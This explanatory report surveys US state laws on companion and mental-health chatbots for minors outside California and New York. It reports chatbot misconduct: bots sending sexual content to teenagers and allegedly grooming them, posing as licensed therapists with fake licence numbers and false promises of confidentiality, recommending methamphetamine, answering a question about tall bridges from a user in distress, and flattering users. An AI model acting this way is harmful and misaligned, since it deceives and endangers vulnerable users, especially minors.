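# State laws and bills on companion and mental-health chatbots for minors, 2025–2026, outside California and New York

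## What the states set out to regulate, and how many acted

A companion chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) system built to sustain a human-like relationship with a user. A mental-health chatbot offers conversation like that between a patient and a therapist, or its maker presents it as doing so. US states began passing laws on both in 2025. A year later, companion chatbots had become the most active area of state AI regulation, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). By the autumn of 2026, California, New York and ten other states had companion-chatbot laws, most of which imposed extra duties towards minors (users under 18). A partly overlapping group of states, with Utah and Illinois among the first, had laws on chatbots in mental-health care.

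### Companions, assistants and therapy bots

A companion chatbot mainly offers the user a relationship. On Character.AI, for instance, users create AI characters and talk with them. A customer-service bot, by contrast, answers questions about an order or an account, and a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, takes on whatever question or task the user brings. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, distinguishes companions from other chatbots by whether they remember earlier conversations and keep up a discussion of the user's personal life or emotional state. In several states, a chatbot must also ask personal questions the user did not invite to count as a companion.

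The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) sets a three-part test. To be covered, a system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking emotional questions that go beyond a reply to the user, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. Because the parts are joined by "and", a chatbot that never raises feelings of its own accord would seem to fall outside the law, however much it remembers from earlier sessions.

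Nebraska's definition is much wider. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) covers any "conversational artificial intelligence service" open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", with no mention of a relationship. It exempts seven categories: tools for developers and researchers, features inside other software, bots confined to a narrow topic, products marketed to businesses, voice assistants on consumer devices, internal business tools, and customer service bots. The law appears to cover a general assistant on its own website, but the same assistant may well be exempt as a feature of another program.

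*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) puts Colorado, Idaho and Iowa in the same broad group as Nebraska, and *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) adds Connecticut. Most of the other companion laws use a definition closer to Hawaii's, which requires a sustained relationship. The choice of definition greatly affects who must comply. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that some laws enacted in 2026 contain language that will exempt most popular chatbots.

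Some customer-service bots are hard to classify, since one bot can handle a refund and then chat about anything else. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that follows data and AI law, notes that many bills exempt such bots without making clear whether customer service must be their primary purpose. Nebraska partly addresses this by exempting a bot only if a business uses it "solely" for customer service, or strictly to give information about its own services and products.

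Mental-health laws focus on the service a chatbot provides rather than its relationship with the user. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they usually aim to stop AI systems from providing therapy without a licensed professional's oversight. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight states with such laws: Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. The two categories overlap in practice because a teenager may treat a companion chatbot as a counsellor, so several companion laws also forbid operators to let a chatbot present itself as a mental-health professional.

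The legal duties fall on the operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to the public. This includes small firms that build companion apps on another company's model. Nebraska and Hawaii expressly exempt the model's developer from liability for a third party's companion product.

### The deaths and lawsuits behind the bills

Juliana Montoya, of Thornton, Colorado, was 13 when she began talking to chatbots on Character.AI in 2023. She died by suicide that November. NPR reports that chat logs on her phone showed the bots introducing sexual content uninvited, which she at first tried to turn away. She later confided in another bot about severe mental-health troubles. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told Colorado lawmakers about the case and pressed for legislation. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that, his parents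 allege, exploited and sexually groomed him. In January 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits, including both families' suits.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his family is suing OpenAI. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so it is unclear whether a companion chatbot law would cover a case like his. A court applying a definition like Hawaii's would have to decide whether the system asked users emotional questions unprompted, while a court applying Nebraska's would mainly consider whether the program primarily simulates conversation.

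Settlements end cases without a court finding on who was responsible, and the Raine suit was still open when NPR reported in September 2026. Legislators were therefore acting on chat logs and allegations rather than judgments. The number of lawsuits was growing, but it is hard to tell by how much. In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of 13 cases, most of them brought by parents of children who had died by suicide or harmed themselves. Six months later, NPR's review found at least 75 suits over alleged harms from chatbots. Some of those were about adults, so the two counts may not cover the same kinds of cases.

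The influence of these cases on the bills is easier to document. The lawsuits complained mainly of designs that create emotional dependency and of missing safeguards such as age checks and parental controls. The Future of Privacy Forum found many of the same concerns in the 2026 proposals. In Iowa, Republican representative Austin Harris pointed to past cases of people harming themselves, according to Iowa Public Radio's *AI safeguards for minors bill awaits governor's signature* (2026). The Washington State Legislature wrote in *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) that it was acting because minors face a greater risk of the systems blurring the line between human and machine, which may lead to emotional dependency, sexual material or the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts.

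Hawaii's legislators also cite a March 2026 verdict against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in their findings as evidence that states can hold companies to account for addictive design. A New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and ordered it to pay $375 million.

Rogers (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, in which 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. Over a third used one for emotional support, role-played relationships or casual conversation. The 72% includes teenagers who tried one only once, and neither figure measures harm, but they suggest that legislators were dealing with an ordinary part of adolescence rather than a fringe product. Some teenagers were exposed to chatbots without seeking them out, because Snapchat, a messaging app, rolled out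 a bot called My AI to all its users in 2023.

### The California and New York templates

Most other states started from two 2025 laws, California's SB 243 and New York's S-3008C. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human, keep a crisis protocol and give minors special protection, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A crisis protocol is a procedure for recognising talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help, such as the 988 lifeline. For minors, operators must also block sexual content and prompt regular breaks. SB 243 includes a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue instead of waiting for the state attorney general to act. New York's law requires less: a crisis protocol and a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to a machine. Both requirements apply to all users,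 with no extra duties towards minors. California's definition covers systems capable of simulating a social relationship, while New York's depends on what the system does, such as remembering users between sessions or starting emotional conversations.

Later legislatures mixed these parts. NPR describes the bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington as largely modelled on SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry. The bills follow SB 243 more closely in their duties than in their definitions. Hawaii's three-part test resembles New York's approach, and Iowa dropped the relationship requirement.

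### How many bills and how many laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year by November 2026. In March the organisation had counted 98 in 34 states, of which Democrats introduced 53% and Republicans 46%. Both totals include every kind of chatbot bill. Only about half of the bills in the March count dealt specifically with companions, so dividing the number of companion laws by 126 would understate the share of companion bills that became law.

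Counts of enacted laws disagree more. Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reported 14 "companion-chatbot or similar" laws enacted in 2026 by 1 July. Six came from states where Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers, and eight from states where Republicans do. In August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws from 15 states. In September, Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, counted 12 states with enacted laws.

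The last two counts can be reconciled exactly. Gluck and Fryc include 2025 laws from Maine, New Hampshire and Utah that cover chatbots but are not companion laws in the narrower sense; Utah's, for example, concerns mental-health chatbots. Without those three states, twelve remain. New York appears twice on the list because it passed a further measure in its 2026 budget, which accounts for the extra law. Leaving out California and New York gives the ten states in the table below.

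The NYU figure leaves out laws passed in 2025 and predates Hawaii's signing on 14 July. It can include only nine of the ten states, so DLA Piper's lawyers do not treat at least four of the fourteen laws, and probably five, as companion laws. Babwah Brennen does not name the states, but the word "similar" could cover measures such as Tennessee's 2026 statute on mental health and AI, which WashU Law lists.

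This affects the party split. The NYU tally includes eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic-controlled ones. The table's ten states include six controlled by Democrats and four by Republicans, counting Nebraska, whose legislature is formally nonpartisan, as Republican. Both tallies support the more modest claim that states controlled by each party passed laws.

Some of the confusion over how many states have acted arises because counts lag behind new laws. In May, DLA Piper (2026) called Connecticut's law the seventh of its kind but left out Nebraska's, which the governor had approved on 14 April. It may have missed Nebraska's chatbot rules because they share a bill with an act on farm data. MultiState's June survey gives a total of twelve states but names only eleven, and lists Hawaii separately as awaiting signature.

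| State | Bill | Signed | Duties take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | HB 2225 | 24 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Idaho | S 1297 | 31 March 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | 31 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | 14 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | By 3 May 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Georgia | SB 540 | 11 May 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | 27 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
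| Colorado | HB26-1263 | 29 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Rhode Island | S 2195 | By end of June 2026 | 2027 |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | 14 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |

Connecticut's governor announced his signature on 2 June, in the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), but Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) dates the signing to 27 May. Iowa's date, 3 May, is that of a list from the Office of the Governor of Iowa (2026) that includes the bill, which may have been signed slightly earlier. Rhode Island's law is listed as enacted in MultiState's June survey and as signed in Gluck and Fryc's list, but neither gives a day. Colorado's act took effect on 12 August 2026, on the timetable given by Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2026), but the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial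 Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) sets 1 January 2027 as the start of the operators' duties. The dates for Washington, Oregon and Georgia come from Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions* (2026) and PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540* (2026).

California and New York, the two template states, have gone further since the start of September. California's governor signed a group of child-safety bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). In October New York enacted S 9051, which bars twelve categories of unsafe chatbot feature for minors and requires operators to check ages by more than one method (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).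 The ten other states had worked from the earlier, lighter versions.

Only one of those ten laws, Hawaii's, was in force at the start of December 2026. Four more take effect on 1 January 2027 and another four on 1 July. Rhode Island's is due sometime that year.

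## How Utah and Illinois regulate mental-health chatbots

Most of the companion laws do not take effect until 2027, but several states have had rules on mental-health chatbots in force since 2025. Utah permits mental-health chatbots and regulates their conduct, while Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people, so a company may not offer a chatbot as a therapist. Both laws protect users of every age, but neither adds duties towards minors or requires operators to find out how old a user is.

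### Utah: a permitted product with conditions

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), usually called HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025. A system counts as a mental-health chatbot if it uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a patient has with a licensed therapist, and if the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition. "Supplier" is Utah's term for the operator, and Gluck (2025) shows in *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* that it includes businesses that never deal with the consumer directly.

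Because of the reasonable-person test, a company probably cannot avoid the act just by writing "not a therapist" in its terms of service. The definition excludes tools that only give scripted output, such as guided meditations, and tools that only analyse what a person writes in order to match them with a human therapist. An app that combines scripted breathing exercises with free conversation is still covered.

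The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before the user can access its features, at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks. New York's rule is stricter, requiring a reminder every three hours. A teenager who opened the app every day could go months without a second disclosure unless she asked.

A supplier may not sell a user's messages or health information, or share them with third parties. It may give health information to a health-care provider who requests it with the user's consent, or to the user's health plan at the user's request. It may also give health information to a contractor the chatbot needs to work, if both companies follow federal health-privacy rules. These exceptions cover messages only if they count as health information. A message about panic attacks does under the act's broad definition, but one about homework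 probably does not. This could cause problems for a small firm that runs its app on another company's model, because it has to send every message to that company to get a reply.

The chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie. The supplier may not use a user's messages to choose which product to advertise or to tailor the advertisement. It also may not use them to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The chatbot may recommend a licensed professional, including a specific one.

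Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces these rules. Its director can impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. The division can also sue, and a court may order the company to stop, make it give up the money it earned from the violation, and fine it up to $2,500 per violation. A company that violates an order can be fined up to $5,000 each time. The act does not give users a right to sue.

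### Utah's affirmative defence

HB 452 also offers suppliers an affirmative defence, a set of facts that defeats liability if the defendant proves them. It applies only to actions under two subsections of Utah's professional licensing code. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, describes it as a shield against claims that a company practised therapy without a licence. It gives no protection against the $2,500 fines. To use it, a supplier must prove that it:

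- created, maintained and implemented a written policy with the contents the act prescribes;
- filed the policy with the state, along with its name and address, the chatbot's name and a fee;
- complied with everything in the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation;
- keeps documentation of the underlying models, the training data, its compliance with federal health-privacy rules, its handling of user data, and its continuing work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety.

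The policy must state the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, and describe fifteen procedures. Some require the company to involve licensed therapists in development and review, follow clinical best practice, and regularly and objectively review safety, accuracy and efficacy, though it may do this internally. Others require it to identify foreseeable harms and detail what it does to prevent them, give users a way to report harmful conversations, assess and respond to risks to users or other people, and respond in real time to an acute risk of physical harm.

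The policy must also explain how the company tells users how to use the chatbot safely, makes sure they understand that they are talking to an AI, and makes clear what the AI is for and what it cannot do. It must cover how the company prevents discrimination, puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit, and complies with privacy and consumer-protection rules, including those in HB 452. A company that breaks the disclosure rule may therefore lose its defence as well as paying a fine.

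Testing looks like the hardest procedure to carry out. Before release and regularly afterwards, the company must test that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. The act gives no method for measuring the risk of ordinary therapy.

Meeting these conditions is voluntary. A supplier that files nothing can still operate in Utah, but it cannot use the defence if the state accuses it of unlicensed practice. HB 452 therefore does not strictly require a mental-health chatbot to recognise talk of suicide, because having a procedure for emergencies is only a condition of the defence.

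A 2024 law created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state relaxes certain rules for companies while they test a product. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the office made mental-health chatbots an early priority and consulted interested parties. Its first sandbox agreement involved a mental-health chatbot for students. The consultation and the agreement both helped shape HB 452.

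Utah's later sandbox agreements have been more contentious. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) lists two from early 2026, one with a company that renews prescriptions and one with an AI psychiatry company. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the prescription pilot, complaining that nobody had consulted it. State officials refused because a physician still reviewed every renewal. They promised to consult the board on future health-care agreements.

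### Illinois: therapy only from licensed people

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (HB 1806) took effect when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which enforces the act, said in its press release *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that both chambers had passed it unanimously.

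Under the act's central rule, no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. On its own, "improve" might cover much of what a wellness app does.

The rule exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials or educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. Peer support must come from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, so a chatbot could hardly qualify. Human health coaches have no separate exemption, and Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) advises companies that employ them to check that the coaching does not amount to therapy.

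A licensed therapist may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and routine messages. The therapist may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes keeping notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding referrals. If the therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for that support, they must first give the client or a legal representative written notice of the tool and its purpose, then get written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent after giving it.

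Even with consent, the therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The act's definition of "licensed professional" excludes physicians, so these limits, as written, do not apply to psychiatrists.

The department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances. Like Utah's act, HB 1806 gives users no new right to sue.

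### Nevada, Tennessee and the other laws of 2026

Nevada acted before Illinois, although some press coverage called Illinois the first state to ban AI therapy. Nevada's governor signed AB 406 on 5 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from offering an AI system that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental-health care if a human provided it. Companies also may not claim, even by implication, that a system can provide such care, or knowingly program it to call itself a therapist, counsellor or doctor. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care are exempt.

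Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Those employees may use AI for administration, or under a policy that the state's Department of Education must write.

Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since 1 July 2026, is much narrower. It bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental-health professional (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). The law is less than a page long, but it includes a private right of action (LexBlog, 2026).

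*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. "Ban" overstates Tennessee's law, which prohibits a claim but not the chatbots themselves. Tobey and colleagues' list of states with mental-health laws omits Colorado but adds Utah and Delaware, so the two lists together cover nine states. Missouri is on neither list, but its legislature sent the governor a bill with a therapy-chatbot ban, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (Engine, 2026).

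| State | In force | Main rule for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Utah (HB 452) | 7 May 2025 | May offer mental-health chatbots, subject to disclosure, data and advertising rules |
| Nevada (AB 406) | 1 July 2025 | May not offer AI programmed to give care, or claim that AI can give it |
| Illinois (HB 1806) | 1 August 2025 | May not offer therapy unless a licensed person conducts it |
| Vermont (H.816) | 17 June 2026 | May not offer mental-health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study |
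| Tennessee (SB 1580) | 1 July 2026 | May not claim that AI is, or can act as, a mental-health professional |
| Maine (LD 2082) | 29 July 2026 | May not offer therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado (HB26-1195) | 12 August 2026 | May not offer AI therapy chatbots |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 or 1 January 2027 | May not offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |

Rhode Island has two dates because Manatt Health gives the earlier one and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives the later one.

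Most of the 2026 laws borrow from Illinois's law, with changes. Maine requires therapists who record sessions to tell clients how the AI tool will store their data, use it for training and delete it. Colorado also bars public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system performs.

Vermont's text differs most from Illinois's. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) exempts studies that an ethics or privacy board has approved. It also lets professionals prescribe or recommend software that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, if they review and approve the services. Private parties can sue under the state's consumer-protection law.

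### A worked example

Suppose a 15-year-old describes her panic attacks to a wellness app marketed as an AI therapist. Under Utah's HB 452, the app is plainly a mental-health chatbot. It may coach her through an attack if it has told her it is an AI. The company may not sell her account of the attacks or use it to choose advertisements. The law does not require anyone to check her age or tell a parent. If she mentions self-harm, the law imposes no specific duty to respond unless the company has chosen to file a policy.

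In Illinois, a company breaks the law by advertising AI therapy, even before anyone uses the chatbot. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* notes that the law does not penalise people who seek advice from AI.

The company could then rename the app a self-care tool. This would probably make little difference in Utah if a reasonable person would still expect the app to help with panic attacks. It might work in Illinois, which exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, but it is unclear whether "materials" include a chatbot that answers a distressed teenager in its own words. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) describes meditation apps such as Calm as permitted, but these are a much easier case.

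When a user brings a mental-health problem to a general assistant that its maker does not present as a therapist, Utah's HB 452 applies only if a reasonable person would believe that the assistant can provide therapy or help users manage a mental-health condition. Many people use assistants for these purposes, and a court could decide either way. If HB 452 does not apply, Utah's general AI law still requires disclosure in consumer transactions, but only when the user clearly asks.

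The Illinois act does not mention general assistants. Without advertising as evidence, the state would have to argue that the company "provides" therapy whenever its product answers a mental-health question. The definition of therapy might cover such answers, but that would be a bold reading. Nevada's "specifically programmed" test more clearly excludes general assistants, and Tennessee's law would not apply unless the company made the claim it forbids. Neither Utah nor Illinois is among the ten states with companion laws, so the crisis protocols in those laws do not apply in either state.

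### How companies and regulators have responded

Ash, an app that its maker marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped letting Illinois users set up profiles. Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed available. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, reports that Earkick's makers at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it when users did, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025 they changed the app's description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". If the new description takes Earkick outside the Illinois act, the act has changed how the company describes the app but not necessarily how the chatbot talks with users.

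Another app shut down entirely in late 2025. Its makers cited safety concerns and the unclear line between care and wellness, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down* (2025).

No fine under the Illinois act appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Texas and Pennsylvania, which have no such laws, have acted under older ones. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over claims that they market themselves as mental-health tools. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for the unlicensed practice of medicine. Lopopolo reports that a state investigator posing as a patient talked to a chatbot called Emilie, which presented itself as a psychiatrist and gave a licence number that the state considers invalid. If Pennsylvania wins, other states may find that their licensing laws already cover chatbots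 that pose as clinicians.

### Whether to ban AI therapy

Supporters of the Illinois act mainly argue that chatbots are not held to the professional standards that apply to therapists, who need a licence, answer to a regulator and can lose the right to practise. The Consumer Federation of America, which welcomed the act, complained to regulators in every state that therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio gave made-up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation cited a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended methamphetamine to a fictional recovering addict.

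The department also justified the act by saying it would protect the jobs of the state's therapists. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped develop the law. The profession had a stake in the outcome, though that does not make the safety argument wrong.

Opponents point to the shortage of care. Popular Science cites research that nearly half of the people who could benefit from therapy cannot get it. Many young people already use chatbots instead. Behavioral Health Business reports a survey in which about 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental-health advice. Of these, 93% found the advice helpful and about two-thirds sought it at least monthly. However, users' approval is poor evidence that the advice is safe, because many of these apps support whatever the user says when a therapist might challenge it.

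Ash's makers told Illinois users that the law had banned their app while leaving general chatbots "free to cause harm". The worked example suggests they have a point about the law's reach. Some people who lose a therapy app seem likely to turn to a general assistant, but the law's reach doesn't establish that they will. *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, adds that a ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment before anyone knows how well it works.

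The best evidence for that possibility is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Its developers published the trial in March 2025, and it was the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental-health treatment. It compared people with diagnosed depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used Therabot with those who did not. After eight weeks, Shastri reports, the users had meaningfully lower symptoms and rated the chatbot as similar to a therapist.

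The trial compared Therabot users with people who did not have the chatbot, so it cannot show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist. The researchers trained it on material they wrote themselves, and a person monitored every exchange and stepped in when a reply was harmful or unsupported by evidence. Commercial apps may not have such monitoring. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist whose laboratory leads the work, wants larger studies and more caution from the field.

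Tests of products already on the market are less encouraging. Popular Science describes a study in which several therapy chatbots repeatedly enabled dangerous behaviour, including suicidal thinking and delusions. In one test, researchers posing as a user said they had just lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. The chatbot expressed sympathy and then answered the question. Examples like this show that such failures happen, but not how often, or whether a general assistant would have done better.

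The evidence for stopping companies from selling untested chatbots as therapists is stronger than the evidence for permanently banning all therapy chatbots. Jacobson objects that Illinois gave developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills on behalf of social workers, replies that a shortage of therapists is no reason to give people in serious distress a chatbot instead. Vermont's exceptions for approved research and federally authorised software partly meet Jacobson's objection, but still keep a professional involved outside research settings.

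## What companion-chatbot laws require when the user is a minor

Tobey and colleagues compared the ten states' companion-chatbot laws and found that only Rhode Island's adds no duties towards minors. In the other states, a teenager gets extra protection only if the law covers the chatbot. In most of them, protection also depends on what the operator knows about the user's age.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

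The final text from the Washington State Legislature defines companion chatbots broadly, as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The system need not be designed as a companion, so a general assistant that remembers earlier conversations may well qualify. The exemption for virtual assistants covers only stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, although Hunton lists general virtual assistants as exempt.

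Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* use much the same three-part test as Hawaii, so they probably don't cover a chatbot that never asks emotional questions unprompted. Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) and Iowa's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* instead cover services that mainly simulate human conversation, much as Nebraska's law does.

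All four main laws considered here exempt some customer-service bots. Idaho exempts a chatbot "used only for customer service", and Oregon requires that the software operate "solely" for an exempt purpose. Georgia's exemption is looser because a bot can qualify either by not sustaining a relationship or by not being designed to elicit emotional attachment. A shop's chatbot that remembers its customers could therefore stay exempt in Georgia. All four laws also exempt video-game characters that talk only about the game and avoid subjects such as self-harm. Georgia extends this exemption to chatbots tied to films, television and theme parks.

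The exemption for built-in chatbots probably matters most to teenagers. Idaho's law exempts a "feature within another software application" unless the larger application is itself a conversational AI service. Nebraska has a similar exemption. A social network does not primarily simulate human conversation, so a chatbot inside one would seem to fall outside both laws, even if it behaves like a companion. The operator would then have no duties under either law, including the duty to have a crisis protocol. Washington, Oregon and Georgia have no general exemption for built-in chatbots.

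### How the operator learns that a user is a minor

Most of the laws use a knowledge standard, which sets how sure an operator must be that a user is a minor before the extra duties apply. Idaho requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Iowa's test appears to be almost the same, based on a General Assembly amendment that matched a House bill to the Senate bill that became law. Oregon's duties apply if the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is a minor, and most of Georgia's apply if it "knows or reasonably should have known".

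Oregon's requirements for minors apply when the operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor. A user's mention of a tenth-grade biology test would probably meet that standard. In Idaho, which requires reasonable certainty, that one remark may not be enough, since the user could be a teacher or an adult playing a character.

Washington's duties apply if the operator knows that the user is a minor, or if the chatbot is "directed to minors". The operator of a children's companion app therefore has these duties even if it doesn't know a user's age. Georgia has a similar rule for many of its duties, but its ban on certain engagement techniques, such as excessive praise, applies regardless of what the operator knows. An operator could in principle break that ban without knowing any user's age.

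A knowledge standard spares users an age check, but it gives companies a reason not to learn users' ages. This is a particular problem under Idaho's test and for general-audience chatbots in Washington, because an operator that never asks a user's age will seldom be certain of it.

Colorado instead requires age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age). Operators must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the ages of account holders and other users, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The duties towards minors still begin only when the operator knows the user is a minor. An estimate gives a probability, so when those duties begin will depend largely on how confident an estimate must be to count as knowledge.

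Georgia requires operators to use age assurance only before a user can access a feature that may generate sexually explicit content. They may estimate the user's age, rely on account information or, where necessary, check the user's identity.

### Privacy and free-speech objections

To find the minors among its users, an operator has to assess the adults too, which could mean analysing their conversations, scanning their faces or collecting identity documents. People who ask chatbots about illness or sexuality may have good reason to stay anonymous, and hackers could steal the data a company collects.

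Georgia's law partly addresses this by limiting age checks to sexually explicit features. Operators must collect as little personal information as possible, and may not sell it or use it for any other purpose. They may keep it for 24 hours "or another specified time if permitted by law", whichever is longer, so 24 hours is not a firm limit. Colorado's age estimates also cover ordinary conversation, so they affect many more adults.

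The First Amendment objection is that the laws restrict what minors can read and may force adults to prove their age to read the same material. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Romantic but non-sexual role-play seems closer to those games than to pornography.

Defenders of the laws can reply that states are regulating how a product behaves towards children, not the ideas it expresses. They can also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. The ruling gives good support to Georgia's age check before sexually explicit features, but much less to Colorado's age estimates for ordinary conversation or to bans on simulated romance.

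Courts also have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at an early stage of the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point. None of these three cases tested a companion-chatbot law.

Vague wording is another weakness. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying that New York's October 2026 law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Washington and Georgia may face the same difficulty, since both restrict "excessive praise" without defining it. Colorado's and Georgia's laws each include a clause saying that they do not authorise content moderation that violates the US Constitution.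 Such a clause might encourage a court to read the law narrowly, but it could not save a rule that the court found unconstitutional.

### What a chatbot may not do with a minor

A company that complies with California's 2025 law may still violate Washington's or Oregon's. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), those two states' laws have stronger limits on manipulative engagement than California's.

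**Romance.** Washington's list of manipulative techniques includes "mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds". Oregon requires operators to try to prevent both statements that "simulate romantic interest or are sexual innuendo" and role-play of romantic relationships between adults and minors.

Oregon's ban on romantic statements has a drafting problem because it appears in a list of statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the chatbot is human. An operator could argue that a chatbot may flirt with a teenager as long as it keeps disclosing that it is an AI. The legislature probably meant romantic statements to count automatically, because otherwise there was little point in listing them. Idaho's law has the same structure. Georgia avoids the problem by listing "simulating a romantic or sexual relationship with the minor" as a separate item.

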